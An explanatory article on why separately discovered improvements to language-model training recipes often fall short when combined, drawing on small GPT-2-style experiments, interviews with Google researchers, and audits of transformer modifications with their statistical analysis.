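# Why separately discovered machine learning improvements often fail to add up

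## What it means for training improvements to add up

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its predictions depend on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model predicts a great deal of text in batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. Engineers make many choices about this process, and much machine learning research is a search for better ones. A team tries one change, compares the result with an unchanged model, and reports how much the change helped.

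Developers then want to use many such changes at once. The combined improvement is often smaller than expected from the separate reports, and occasionally a change that helped alone makes the combination worse. The size and cause of this shortfall are disputed. Settling either question requires a definition of "adding up", which depends partly on the units used to measure improvement.

### Recipes, baselines and loss

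A *training recipe* is the full set of choices that produces a model: its architecture (how its calculations are arranged), the optimizer (the algorithm that updates its parameters), the numerical settings, the data, and the schedule for changing settings during training. The *baseline* is the recipe that a change is measured against.

Giles Thomas's blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32a* (2026) provides a small, well-documented example. It describes a baseline modelled on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The baseline was trained on 3.26 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that software splits text into. Training took about three hours and 24 minutes on eight rented graphics processors and cost about $35.

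An *ablation* is an experiment that adds or removes one component to measure its effect. Thomas's baseline used dropout, which sets a random 10% of the model's internal signals to zero at each training step. Thomas trained the model again without dropout, changing nothing else, and compared the two models on text that neither had seen.

That comparison uses *loss*, the model's average prediction error on held-out text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token, averaged over all tokens in the text. Loss is measured in nats per token, and lower is better. Thomas's baseline had a loss of 3.692, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 40 (a geometric average). The original GPT-2 scored 3.500 on the same text, or about 1 in 33. Removing dropout lowered the loss of Thomas's model to 3.641, an improvement of 0.05.

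Loss is smooth and easy to measure, but it is only a stand-in for what people want from a model. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter model, reports that held-out loss on the training distribution was a poor predictor of how models ranked on benchmarks. The gains from a set of changes could therefore add up perfectly in loss and still raise a model's score on a math test less than expected.

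### Seed noise

Training uses random numbers, mainly to choose the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. A number called the seed determines these random numbers. *Seed noise* is the variation between runs of the same recipe that differ only in their seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language (2026)* compares measuring seed noise to calibrating an instrument: before claiming that two objects differ in length, one measures the same object twice to learn how precise the ruler is.

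Thomas's *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026) tested how much the GPT-2-style baseline varies between runs. Repeating the run with the same seed, on a different machine more than a month later, gave a bit-for-bit identical model. Two runs with new seeds gave losses of 3.673 and 3.654, compared with 3.692 for the original, so changing the seed lowered the loss by as much as 0.038 with no improvement to the recipe.

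Results vary less between repeated runs in some other setups. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, estimated a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats for small models, against about 0.015 in Thomas's three runs. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) estimated the variation due to the seed at 0.0027, after subtracting the error from testing on a finite sample of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found 0.008 for a model with 300 million parameters and only 200 million tokens of data. A gain of 0.01 from a single pair of runs would be fairly good evidence in Sengupta's setup and almost none in Thomas's.

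### Compute-equivalent gain

A drop of 0.05 nats means little to most readers, and it is hard to compare with a better score on an exam. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common currency. The *compute-equivalent gain* of a change is the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach a given performance. They calculate it in four steps:

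1. Train a model without the change, using an amount of computation C, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the change, using the same C, and measure again.
3. Estimate the computation C′ that the unchanged recipe would need to match the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the unchanged recipe would need five times the computation to catch up, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues had in mind improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but researchers now use the measure for training changes too. For instance, *Hierarchical Residuals (2026)* tests a new way of carrying information between a model's layers and estimates that the unchanged recipe needs 1.30 times as much computation to reach a loss of 3.00.

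The third step introduces the uncertainty. Researchers usually don't train the larger baseline model that would supply C′ directly. They fit a curve of loss against computation to several baseline runs and read C′ off the curve, so an error in the curve becomes an error in the gain. The gain can also vary with scale. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals (2026)* reports gains of 1.3, 1.8 and 1.7 for one architectural change at 100 million, 350 million and 1 billion parameters.

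### Sums, products and the share retained

Suppose change A lowers loss by 0.05 and change B lowers it by 0.04, each tested against the same baseline. The changes are additive in loss if using both lowers it by 0.09 from that baseline.

Compute-equivalent gains multiply rather than add. If one change halves the computation required and another cuts what remains to a third, a sixth of the original computation is left. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the conventional assumption, under which gains of 2 and 3 should combine to 6.

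The *share retained* is the measured combined gain divided by the gain predicted from separate tests. If A and B together lower loss by 0.07 when the predicted reduction was 0.09, they retain 0.07/0.09, or 78%. For compute-equivalent gains, the share is the ratio of their logarithms. Two twofold gains that combine to a threefold one retain log 3/log 4, or 79%. If the combination has no benefit at all (a gain of 1 against a prediction of 4), the share is zero. Dividing the gains directly would give a similar figure in the first case, 75%, but would wrongly give 25% in the second.

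Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern recipe with the LSTM, an older type of language model, and measured a combined gain of a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate estimates had predicted a factor of 21.7. The share retained is 67% on a log scale, even though the predicted factor was nearly three times too large.

### Interactions

Sengupta uses the word *interaction* for a case in which one change alters how well another works. Its size is the amount by which one change alters the benefit of the other, and measuring it for two changes takes four recipes:

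L(both) − L(A) − L(B) + L(neither)

where L is the loss. Epidemiologists use the same four-term formula to ask whether two risk factors are worse together than their separate effects imply; *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* gives its name there as the interaction contrast.

To continue the example, suppose the loss is 3.70 for the baseline, 3.65 with A alone, 3.66 with B alone, and 3.63 with both. The interaction is 3.63 − 3.65 − 3.66 + 3.70 = +0.02. A positive interaction means that the two changes together lower loss by less than the sum of their separate reductions. Here, A lowers loss by 0.05 on its own but by only 0.03 when added to B, and the 0.02 difference is the interaction. Zero means that the changes add exactly, and a negative result means that they reinforce each other.

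Interactions of both signs occur in practice. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining (2026)* tested ways of varying the training task when text is scarce. Corrupting random tokens interfered strongly with training the model to predict tokens at positions other than the next one, while presenting text in reverse order combined well with it.

Estimates of the combined gain depend on whether the tests add changes or remove them. The example added each change to a plain baseline. If someone instead started from the recipe with both changes and removed one at a time, loss would rise by 0.03 without A and by 0.02 without B. Those add to 0.05, but removing both raises loss by 0.07. So when the interaction is positive, summing the individual effects overestimates the combined gain in addition tests and underestimates it in removal tests. When the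 interaction is negative, these errors are reversed.

This affects how to read the results of Gundlach and colleagues, who mostly measured components by reverting them one at a time in a modern recipe. Reverting four components singly predicted a combined gain of 3.55, but reverting all four together showed a gain of only 1.33. By the arithmetic above, each of these components helps more when the others are present. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to a Model T engine, which might perform worse in an otherwise modern car than it did in a Model T. The single reversions did fail to predict the combined gain, but this is different from new changes that each appear to help on an old baseline and then interfere with each other when combined.

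### The scale of measurement

Whether two changes interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, notes that two factors that are additive on one scale may interact on another, and that changing the scale can remove some interactions.

For language models, the relevant curve relates loss to computation. No model can bring its loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable. The loss that even a perfect model would have is called irreducible, and the rest is reducible. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the reducible loss of a modern recipe was proportional to computation raised to the power −0.093. A compute-equivalent gain of 2 has the same effect on loss as doubling the computation, so it multiplies reducible loss by 2 to the power −0.093, or 0.9376, which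 is a reduction of 6.24%.

If two such changes combine perfectly, for a compute-equivalent gain of exactly 4, reducible loss falls to 0.9376 × 0.9376 = 0.879 of its old value, a cut of 12.1%. Adding the two separate cuts would have predicted 12.5%, so the combination falls slightly short when measured in loss but not when measured in compute. If the cuts in loss had instead added exactly, to the full 12.5%, the combined compute-equivalent gain would have been about 4.2.

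The gains fall short here only because the second change takes its 6.24% from the smaller amount left by the first. Some of any shortfall in loss is therefore an artefact of the scale. This artefact is slight for gains of a few percent and grows with the size of the gains.

An interaction that reverses the sign of an effect is more robust to the choice of scale. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, points out that if a factor raises a measurement under one condition and lowers it under another, no rescaling that preserves the order of the measurements can remove the reversal. If improvement A helps alone but hurts when added to B, it does so whether the effect is measured in nats or in computation.

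### Five changes to a small model

Between February and April 2026 Thomas tested a series of changes to the baseline described above, a model of 163 million parameters, and then put the successful ones together. Thomas's *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32j* reports the combination. Five changes had lowered loss on their own and were cheap enough to keep:

- gradient clipping, which caps the size of an update when a batch of text produces an extreme one;
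- attention bias, which adds learned constants to the part of the model that decides which earlier tokens matter;
- a lower weight decay, the steady pull of parameters towards zero (0.01 in place of 0.1);
- no dropout;
- a higher learning rate, meaning larger updates, with a schedule that raises it over the first 5% of the run and then lowers it.

Trying every combination of five changes would have taken 32 runs at about $50 each, so Thomas ruled that out and settled for three runs that combined changes. In the table, "predicted" is the sum of the gains each change produced separately.

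| Recipe | Loss | Gain | Predicted | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.692 | | | |
| Gradient clipping | 3.678 | 0.013 | | |
| Attention bias | 3.669 | 0.022 | | |
| Lower weight decay | 3.643 | 0.049 | | |
| No dropout | 3.641 | 0.050 | | |
| New learning rate | 3.602 | 0.090 | | |
| Clipping, no dropout, new learning rate | 3.590 | 0.101 | 0.153 | 66% |
| The same plus lower weight decay | 3.578 | 0.114 | 0.202 | 56% |
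| All five | 3.604 | 0.087 | 0.224 | 39% |

The model was marginally worse with all five changes than with the new learning rate alone. Leaving out the attention bias gave the best result of the series, but the improvement was still not much more than half the sum of the four separate gains.

Thomas had expected trouble between weight decay and the learning rate, since the two are closely linked in the simplest training algorithms, and was pleasantly surprised that the lower weight decay still helped. It lowered loss by 0.049 on its own, but by only 0.013 on top of the other three changes. The attention bias lowered loss by 0.022 on its own but raised it by 0.027 when added to the four-change recipe, a reversal that no choice of units can remove.

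The four-change recipe fell 0.088 short of its predicted gain, and the curvature of the loss scale explains less than 0.01 of that shortfall. This estimate assumes an irreducible loss of 1.9, which is only illustrative because Gundlach and colleagues used it for a different body of text. Under that assumption, Thomas's baseline had 1.79 nats of reducible loss. Each change removes a percentage of the reducible loss, from 0.7% for gradient clipping to 5.0% for the learning rate. Compounding the four percentages predicts a gain of 0.194, while simple addition predicts 0.202. Curvature still explains less than 0.01 if the irreducible loss is raised to 2.2, the highest value that Gundlach and colleagues allowed in their fits. The recipe kept 57% of its predicted gain when measured in logarithms of compute-equivalent gain, and 56% when measured in loss.

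Noise is a more serious worry, because every figure in the table comes from a single run. Thomas thought that two of the five changes, gradient clipping and the attention bias, might have had no real effect. The bias is harder to judge because adding it also changes the random starting values of the whole model. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds would typically differ by about 0.02 in this setup. The bias's original benefit and its later harm are both about that size, so the reversal may be due to chance.

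The baseline was also an unlucky run, the worst of the three seeds. An unlucky baseline inflates every separate gain, and the inflation is counted four times in the predicted sum but only once in the measured combination, so it accounts for some of the apparent shortfall. Thomas ran two more baselines from the same starting parameters, with different random numbers during training, and the average of the three was 3.684. Measured from that average, the predicted gain is 0.173 and the actual gain is 0.107, or 62% of the prediction. Measured from 3.673, the average of the three runs with entirely different seeds, the predicted gain is 0.127 and the actual gain is 0.095, or 75%. The first correction is probably fairer, because Thomas believed that the four changes left the starting parameters alone, so the runs shared any bad luck in those parameters. The gains fall short either way, but the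 size of the shortfall won't be known until someone repeats the other runs as well.

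## Three views on whether separate findings can be combined

People hold three main views on whether to expect shortfalls like the one in Thomas's best recipe. On the *multiplicative view*, real gains are mostly independent, so their compute-equivalent gains multiply. On the *interference view*, real gains often weaken each other, which makes integration (putting separately tested changes into one recipe, testing them together and fixing what fails) a research problem in its own right. On the *measurement view*, much of the missing gain was an error in the first tests. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form.

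### The case for multiplying

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the picture behind the multiplicative view. When capability is plotted against the logarithm of training computation, a better recipe moves the whole curve to the left. Two such shifts add, so the corresponding efficiency gains multiply. Researchers also multiply the efficiency gain by the computation actually used, and call the result "effective compute".

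Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes progress in similar terms. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he wrote that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers", often small ones of about 1.2, sometimes medium-sized ones of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10. He guessed that overall improvement was about fourfold a year. He didn't say outright that the multipliers multiply together, but if they do, two medium-sized ones or about eight small ones would account for a year's progress.

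The best-known estimate of long-run progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 models and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their starting point was a standard formula for loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the irreducible loss, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year of publication, so a later model behaves as if it were larger and had more data. They extrapolated the trend from 2014 to 2023 and got an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. Multiplying this by the roughly millionfold growth in physical compute gave a 22-billion-fold increase in effective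 compute.

That calculation multiplies progress by scale and includes no separately tested changes. Ho and colleagues came closer to multiplying such changes when they estimated the importance of the transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models. They put its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2 and its share of all algorithmic progress at about 20%, which is log 7 divided by log 20,000. Calculating a share this way makes sense only if gains multiply, so that five gains of 7.2 would give a factor of about 19,000.

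Gundlach and colleagues trace the multiplicative assumption to this paper and to Davidson and colleagues, but the second attribution is doubtful. Davidson and colleagues did multiply gains in one case. They estimated that training InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, on human demonstrations was worth at least a factor of 30, and that further training on human preferences was worth at least 130, for a total of 3,900. However, they measured the second gain against a model that already had the first. When each gain is measured on top of the previous one, at the same level of performance, their product is the total gain by definition, so multiplying them is an assumption only if both are measured against the same original baseline.

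For that second situation, Davidson and colleagues call the product what "one might naively expect". They suspected that the combined gain would be much lower when several improvements served the same task, but they had too little data to check. For example, on one benchmark for Minerva, a Google model for mathematics and science, training on carefully cleaned data had an estimated gain of 67, and cleaned data plus majority voting (generating many answers and submitting the most common one) had a gain of 2,400. No figure existed for voting without the cleaned data, so nobody could compare the combined gain with the product of the separate gains.

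The parts of a training system do different jobs, which is a better argument for treating improvements as independent than the convenience of the arithmetic. Data filtering determines what text the model sees, the architecture determines how the model processes it, and low-level code determines how quickly the chips calculate. If new code runs every training step in half the time, it halves the cost of training whether the text is good or bad.

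Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tested this idea for data and models. It took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained all 49 combinations. A formula that added a model effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Because each combination was trained only once, the other 12% includes noise as well as interactions between model and data. The study concluded that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent.

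Another result in the same study is less favourable. Model improvements alone gave a 1.24-fold gain per year and data improvements alone gave a 1.51-fold gain, which would multiply to 1.87-fold if they combined fully. The measured joint gain was 1.57-fold per year, or 72% of the expected gain on a log scale. Over six years, the separate gains of 3.7-fold and 12.0-fold would multiply to 44-fold, but the joint rate compounds to only 15-fold.

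These results can both be true. The 88% describes the whole grid, in which old and new data differ a great deal. A few such large differences can explain most of the variation even if the newest model on the newest data does worse than predicted. Benchmark scores and compute-equivalent gains are also different scales, and the study had to extrapolate some of the compute-equivalent gains. Still, model and data changes are about as separate as two parts of a recipe can be, and together they fell more than a quarter short of the predicted gain on this measure.

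### Integration as research

The fullest public statement of the interference view comes from Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who have had to integrate separate findings themselves. Dean is Google's chief scientist, Shazeer co-invented the transformer, and both help lead Gemini, Google's family of AI models. They described the integration process in a February 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

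Patel asked Shazeer and Dean how they work out which of many changes help a model and which hurt it. Shazeer said that researchers first try to invent improvements in isolation. For this they want baselines and a simple codebase that is easy to copy and alter. Ideally, they would have an idea in the morning, code it and see initial results by the end of the day. Dean added that this is possible at small scale, where an experiment might take an hour or two instead of two weeks. Researchers then do some scaling up before the integration stage, when the team stacks the improvements to see whether they work at large scale and with each other.

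Dean gave an example of how improvements that sound independent can interact. One team improves how the model handles video, and another improves how training updates the parameters. The new update method might affect video more than other kinds of data. His answer was to periodically combine many changes, check that "all the things you think are good are good together", and find out why if they aren't.

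When Patel asked whether failures to stack were rare or constant, Shazeer replied, "It happens 50% of the time." Dean described how the team filters ideas before combining them. Most ideas never get that far, because the first experiment shows little benefit over the baseline. The team scales up the others one at a time, then tests those that still look promising together. Sometimes the combination doesn't work well, and the team has to debug it.

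The 50% figure is an off-the-cuff estimate, and Shazeer didn't say 50% of what. It could mean that half of all bundles of changes contain at least one pair that clashes. For bundles of ten changes, which have 45 pairs each, only about 1.5% of pairs would need to clash, assuming clashes occur independently. If half of all pairs clashed, under the same assumption, only about one bundle in 35 trillion would have no clash. Or Shazeer may have meant that half of the individual changes fail when added to the main recipe, in which case a team would keep about five of the ten. He also didn't say whether a failure means a slightly smaller gain or a worse model.

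Shazeer and Dean gave other reasons why integration is hard. Neural networks are very tolerant of coding errors, so a bug may make the model only slightly worse and go unnoticed. Some bugs even make it better. Every addition to the main system can also slow it down and add risk, so Shazeer wants to keep that system clean, while each researcher wants their own invention included. A change may therefore not be worth adding even if it still helps when combined with others.

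Gundlach and colleagues, who measured 67% of the predicted gain in their joint test, mention an older example of a gain that depends on the architecture. Adam, a popular optimizer, makes transformers more efficient to train, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers. A team therefore can't assume that Adam will give the same gain on one architecture as on another.

Combining changes can still work. Dean said that algorithmic changes, including better data mixtures, contribute at least as much to each new generation of models as hardware and scale do, and that the final recipe includes "a whole bunch" of new things. He thereby concedes much to the multiplicative view, but he and Shazeer deny that a team can know in advance which gains will combine.

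### Gains that were never there

Shazeer is also connected to the measurement view through a 2021 paper he wrote with Fedus, Narang and colleagues. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* found that most of the published modifications it tested gave no meaningful improvement in a shared codebase. If a change does nothing by itself in a new setting, that is enough to explain why it adds nothing to the combined gain.

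False gains could become common if few ideas work. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Shazeer also said, half joking, that a brilliant researcher's idea that seems certain to work has about a 2% chance of working. Suppose a team tests 1,000 such ideas, using a test that detects every good idea but also passes one useless idea in 20 by chance. All 20 good ideas would pass, and so would 49 of the 980 useless ones. About 70% of the apparent improvements would then do nothing, so combining them would produce far less than the predicted gain even if none of them interfered with the others. The good ideas would also tend to look better than they are, because a lucky run makes an idea more likely to be chosen.

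Only two or three of the 49 useless ideas would pass a second, independent test with the same error rate. By Dean's account, Google's team does retest, scaling up each promising change by itself before combining it with others. Noise alone is therefore a weaker explanation for failures inside a careful lab than for failures to reproduce published results. But it can't be ruled out in a careful lab, because larger experiments cost more and teams repeat them less often.

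Running more seeds doesn't fix weak baselines. Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers may choose benchmarks on which their method does well, and are more likely to publish a comparison with larger models when the larger models do badly. They found a related error in their own estimate for chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. They had compared two sizes of Google's PaLM model, but the larger one had been trained on too little data for its size. This made extra computation look less useful than it was, and so made the prompting method look more valuable.

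*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, applies similar reasoning to Amodei's fourfold yearly gain. Over seven years, that rate would compound to a factor of about 16,000, which the post considers implausible. It suggests that optimizing code for a particular hardware setup might bring a 20-fold gain over an early, "slapdash" version but only a threefold gain over one that engineers had already worked on for some months. Companies might also count the same progress twice. Suppose a lab uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, drops to 40% because of communication delays, and then gets back to 60% through better engineering. The lab could record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although it has only returned to its earlier efficiency on a larger cluster.

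The post's author says they have no experience training language models, and the explanation of Amodei's figure is a guess about what Amodei was counting. The author also multiplies gains to explain why matching GPT-2 now costs about 600 times less than training it did in 2019. The proposed factors are 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code optimization and 8 from better data, which multiply to exactly 600. Someone can doubt many of the claimed gains and still expect the real ones to multiply.

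### Four questions that divide the views

The views overlap, so an experiment that finds a shortfall does little to settle the disagreement unless it also shows what caused the shortfall. The disagreement is over four questions.

1. *Are the single gains real?* Everyone accepts that many are not. The dispute is over how many false gains remain after ordinary screening, and the way to find out is to repeat the separate tests with well-tuned baselines, several seeds and a different codebase.

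2. *How much survives combination?* This question is about the gains that pass those repeated tests. If the measurement view is right, the share retained should rise towards 100% as the estimates of the separate gains improve. If real changes interfere, it should stay well below 100% however carefully people measure them.

3. *Does it hold at scale?* *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large amounts of computation, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or even hurts, until computation increases. Multiplying small-scale gains to predict a large-scale result works only for the first kind. Ho and colleagues warned that some innovations probably become obsolete as models grow, and noted that no gain near 22,000 appears directly in their data. Anson Ho went further in the later essay for Epoch AI, conceding that almost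 all existing estimates of this progress were misleading: better data, and the growth of a few scale-dependent gains, may account for much of what researchers had credited to a stream of new algorithms.

4. *Must integration happen in sequence?* If gains multiply, teams can work separately and merge their results at the end. If gains interfere, each accepted change can alter the value of the next, which favours sequential promotion: accept one change, make the result the new baseline, and test the next change against that. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project has an AI agent work this way. Dean's bundles are a compromise, since they test many changes at once and need close study only when something fails. Dean would like to vet 100,000 ideas at a thousandth of full scale, and expects automation to speed up that search. Shazeer's reservation was that experiments at the largest scale don't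 speed up, because a lab runs each of them only once and then has people study the result to work out what happened. Dean replied that more hardware would help.

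## How many published gains survive a common test

An audit can test whether individual gains are real by rebuilding many published changes in one codebase, training each the same way, and comparing each with the same baseline. Google researchers published a well-known audit of transformer changes in 2021, and a Tencent team did another in 2026 with newer changes and larger models. Both teams concluded that most of the changes brought no clear improvement. The 2021 conclusion has held up fairly well. The 2026 conclusion is harder to interpret because it depends on the statistical standard and on which version of each method the team tested.

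### The 2021 audit

By 2021 researchers had proposed many modifications to the transformer, yet the most widely used models contained few of them. To find out why, Narang and colleagues reimplemented more than 40 modifications in a Google codebase called Mesh TensorFlow, which gave 51 modified models, counting variants.

The baseline had 223 million parameters. Each model first learned to fill in missing stretches of web text, over about 34 billion tokens. It then trained further on three tasks: a set of language-understanding tests called SuperGLUE, summarizing articles, and answering factual questions from memory. A separate copy learned to translate English into German from scratch. With few exceptions, the training settings stayed the same throughout. The team also ran each model five times for an eighth of the full training length to measure how much the random seed affected results.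 The baseline's loss had a standard deviation of 0.005 across these runs.

Only 15 of the 51 models finished with a lower loss than the baseline's 1.838, and eight of those beat it by more than 0.02. Five of the eight were versions of the gated linear unit, which multiplies two sets of signals together inside each layer. The best version, SwiGLU, lowered loss by 0.049 and raised the SuperGLUE score from 71.7 to 76.0 without reducing speed. The other three of the eight gave the model up to five times as many parameters, although each training step used only some of them. RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling the model's internal signals, lowered loss by 0.017 and made training 5% faster.

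Most of the rest had no effect or made the model worse. The Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, used about four times as much computation as the baseline, and its final loss was 0.215 higher. The Evolved Transformer, which an automated search produced, had a final loss 0.025 higher than the baseline's.

Most of the successful changes were minor, added parameters or computing time, or were invented in Mesh TensorFlow itself. The last group suggests that a gain may depend on undocumented details of a codebase. SwiGLU and RMSNorm later became standard and are part of the baseline in the 2026 audit, so SwiGLU's gain probably doesn't depend on the codebase, even though Shazeer, who proposed it, co-authored the earlier audit.

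Narang and colleagues considered five explanations for the failures. They doubted that their codebase was unusual, since one of the transformer's inventors had written it and it had produced leading models. They thought their tasks covered most common uses. To check for programming errors, they asked the inventors of 12 methods to review the code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct.

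The researchers tested a fourth explanation, poorly chosen settings, only on the Universal Transformer. After a short run, its loss was 2.40, against 2.182 for the baseline. Of 25 alternative settings, two improved on 2.40, and the best reached 2.265. Both did so by cutting the number of repetitions from 16 to 2 and making the model slightly bigger, which removed most of what set the Universal Transformer apart.

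That left the fifth explanation, that changes to the transformer often don't transfer to other implementations and uses. Narang and colleagues reached it by elimination, and some of their checks were limited. They tuned only one method, and half of the inventors they wrote to never answered. Still, a method's failure in their tests is reasonable evidence that it may not work when added to a different codebase.

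### Nineteen newer changes

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, asked the same question about changes that mostly appeared after the first audit. Their baseline has 1.2 billion parameters and follows the design of Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta. Every run used 23 billion tokens of the same English text and the same optimizer, learning rate and schedule, with no tuning for individual methods.

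The paper refers to 20 modifications, but its results table lists 19 and the baseline. The eight methods reported as indistinguishable from the baseline include the baseline itself. Three of the 19 modifications combine two changes each. The team chose methods that claimed a gain over a standard model and were described in enough detail to rebuild, so the set is not a random sample of the field.

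Zhao and colleagues' main measure is average accuracy on 12 benchmarks, which cover common sense, school science, reading and similar skills. Three baseline runs with different seeds scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, for a mean of 48.29% and a standard deviation of 0.21 points. They ran most methods only once. For each method, they divided its difference from the baseline mean by that standard deviation to get a z-score, and treated scores above 2 or below -2 as nominally significant. By that standard, six methods helped, six hurt, and seven made no detectable difference.

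### Allowing for nineteen chances

A z-score of 2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, so a change that did nothing would still produce a result at least that far from the baseline about one time in 20. That risk is tolerable for one test, but it grows with the number of tests. If all 19 changes were useless and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^19, or about 62%.

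The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of the 19 changes needs a p-value below 0.0026. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the risk of any false alarm among the 19 tests is at most 5%. Multiplying every p-value by 19 and keeping the 0.05 threshold is equivalent. HybridNorm's p-value then rises from 0.0014 to 0.027 and still passes, while QK-Norm's rises from 0.012 to 0.23 and fails.

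| Change | What it does | Accuracy (points) | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Ignores less relevant earlier tokens completely | +0.9 | 0.00015 |
| HybridNorm | Moves the rescaling of signals in half of the model's sublayers | +0.7 | 0.027 |
| QK-Norm | Rescales the signals that the attention step compares | +0.5 | 0.23 |
| Sandwich Norm | Rescales signals both before and after each sublayer | +0.5 | 0.27 |
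| ReLU² | Replaces the gated unit with a simpler squared formula | +0.5 | 0.35 |
| Selective Attention | Lets parts of the model hide tokens from other parts | +0.4 | 0.61 |
| Differential attention | Subtracts one set of attention weights from another | −0.5 | 0.27 |
| LayerScale | Starts each sublayer's contribution close to zero | −0.9 | 0.00018 |
| HyperConnections | Adds a second, slower channel between layers | −2.0 | below 0.001 |
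| AttnRes | Learns how much each layer draws on each earlier one | −6.1 | below 0.001 |
| SSMax | Adjusts the sharpness of attention to the length of the text | −6.2 | below 0.001 |
| Sigmoid Attention | Weighs each earlier token independently of the others | −16.1 | below 0.001 |

Two of the six improvements survive the correction. The other four may still be real, since if all 19 changes were useless, chance would produce on average only about half an improvement with a z-score above 2, and the team found six. A more lenient procedure, Benjamini–Hochberg, limits the expected proportion of false results among those accepted, rather than the chance of accepting even one. It accepts those two plus QK-Norm, Sandwich Norm and ReLU². So the number of changes that "transfer" at this size is two, five or six, depending on the standard.

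All of these figures rely on a noise estimate from three runs, which gives only a rough idea of the true spread, but the z-scores are calculated as if it were known exactly. Student's t-test allows for this uncertainty, and by that test none of the six improvements would reach even the uncorrected 5% level on a single run. Zhao and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of whether their seeds changed the order of the training text. If the order stayed fixed, they probably underestimated the noise.

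Softmax-Cap was an accidental placebo in the table. It limits extreme attention scores, which almost never arose on texts this short, so it was effectively the same as the baseline. It scored 48.54%, above all three baseline runs. Counting it as a fourth baseline run raises HybridNorm's corrected p-value to about 0.07, so HybridNorm no longer passes.

Softpick has better support because the team ran it with three seeds. The runs scored 49.22%, 49.05% and 49.31%, all well above every baseline run. A t-test comparing the three Softpick runs with the three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplied by 19, the p-value is 0.10, which doesn't meet the strict standard, but the runs are consistent enough that a real gain is likely in this setup.

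### When loss and accuracy disagree

Narang and colleagues used loss as a main measure, as many teams still do. These results from Zhao and colleagues show that loss would have been a poor guide to some of the newer changes.

| Recipe | Loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QK-Norm | 2.477 | 48.8% |
| Softpick | 2.481 | 49.2% |
| Baseline | 2.489 | 48.3% |
| Sigmoid Attention | 2.547 | 32.2% |
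| SSMax | 2.563 | 42.1% |
| AttnRes | 2.817 | 42.2% |

Sigmoid Attention's loss was only 2.4% worse than the baseline's, but its accuracy fell by 16 points, to not far above guessing on a set of mostly multiple-choice questions. AttnRes raised loss more than five times as much, yet its accuracy fell by well under half as much. Accuracy fell in both cases when loss rose, but the size of the rise was a poor predictor of how far accuracy fell. Sigmoid Attention's loss gap of 0.058 is also larger than the percentage suggests, since it is about five times QK-Norm's entire gain.

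Loss would have been no better at identifying which methods help. When the team trained the same baseline on a different make of chip, the loss changed by 0.015, more than either QK-Norm or Softpick improved it. The two runs' average accuracy differed by only 0.01 points, but such a close match must be partly luck, since scores on individual benchmarks moved by up to 2.9 points.

The 2021 audit had already found a similar case. A method called transparent attention raised loss by only 0.036 and slightly improved translation, but it lowered the SuperGLUE score from 71.7 to 54.3. Across all the models in that audit, the ranking by loss matched the ranking by SuperGLUE score fairly well (a correlation of 0.87) and the ranking on factual questions less well (0.69).

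Zhao and colleagues argue that Sigmoid Attention collapsed because the model struggles to single out one important token. To predict a token, a model gives each earlier token a weight. The standard formula, softmax, makes the weights add up to one, so the model can put nearly all of the weight on a single token. Sigmoid Attention sets each weight separately. Their best evidence is that accuracy fell from 42% to almost nothing on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Such a failure barely changes average loss if the model can predict most tokens without singling out an earlier one.

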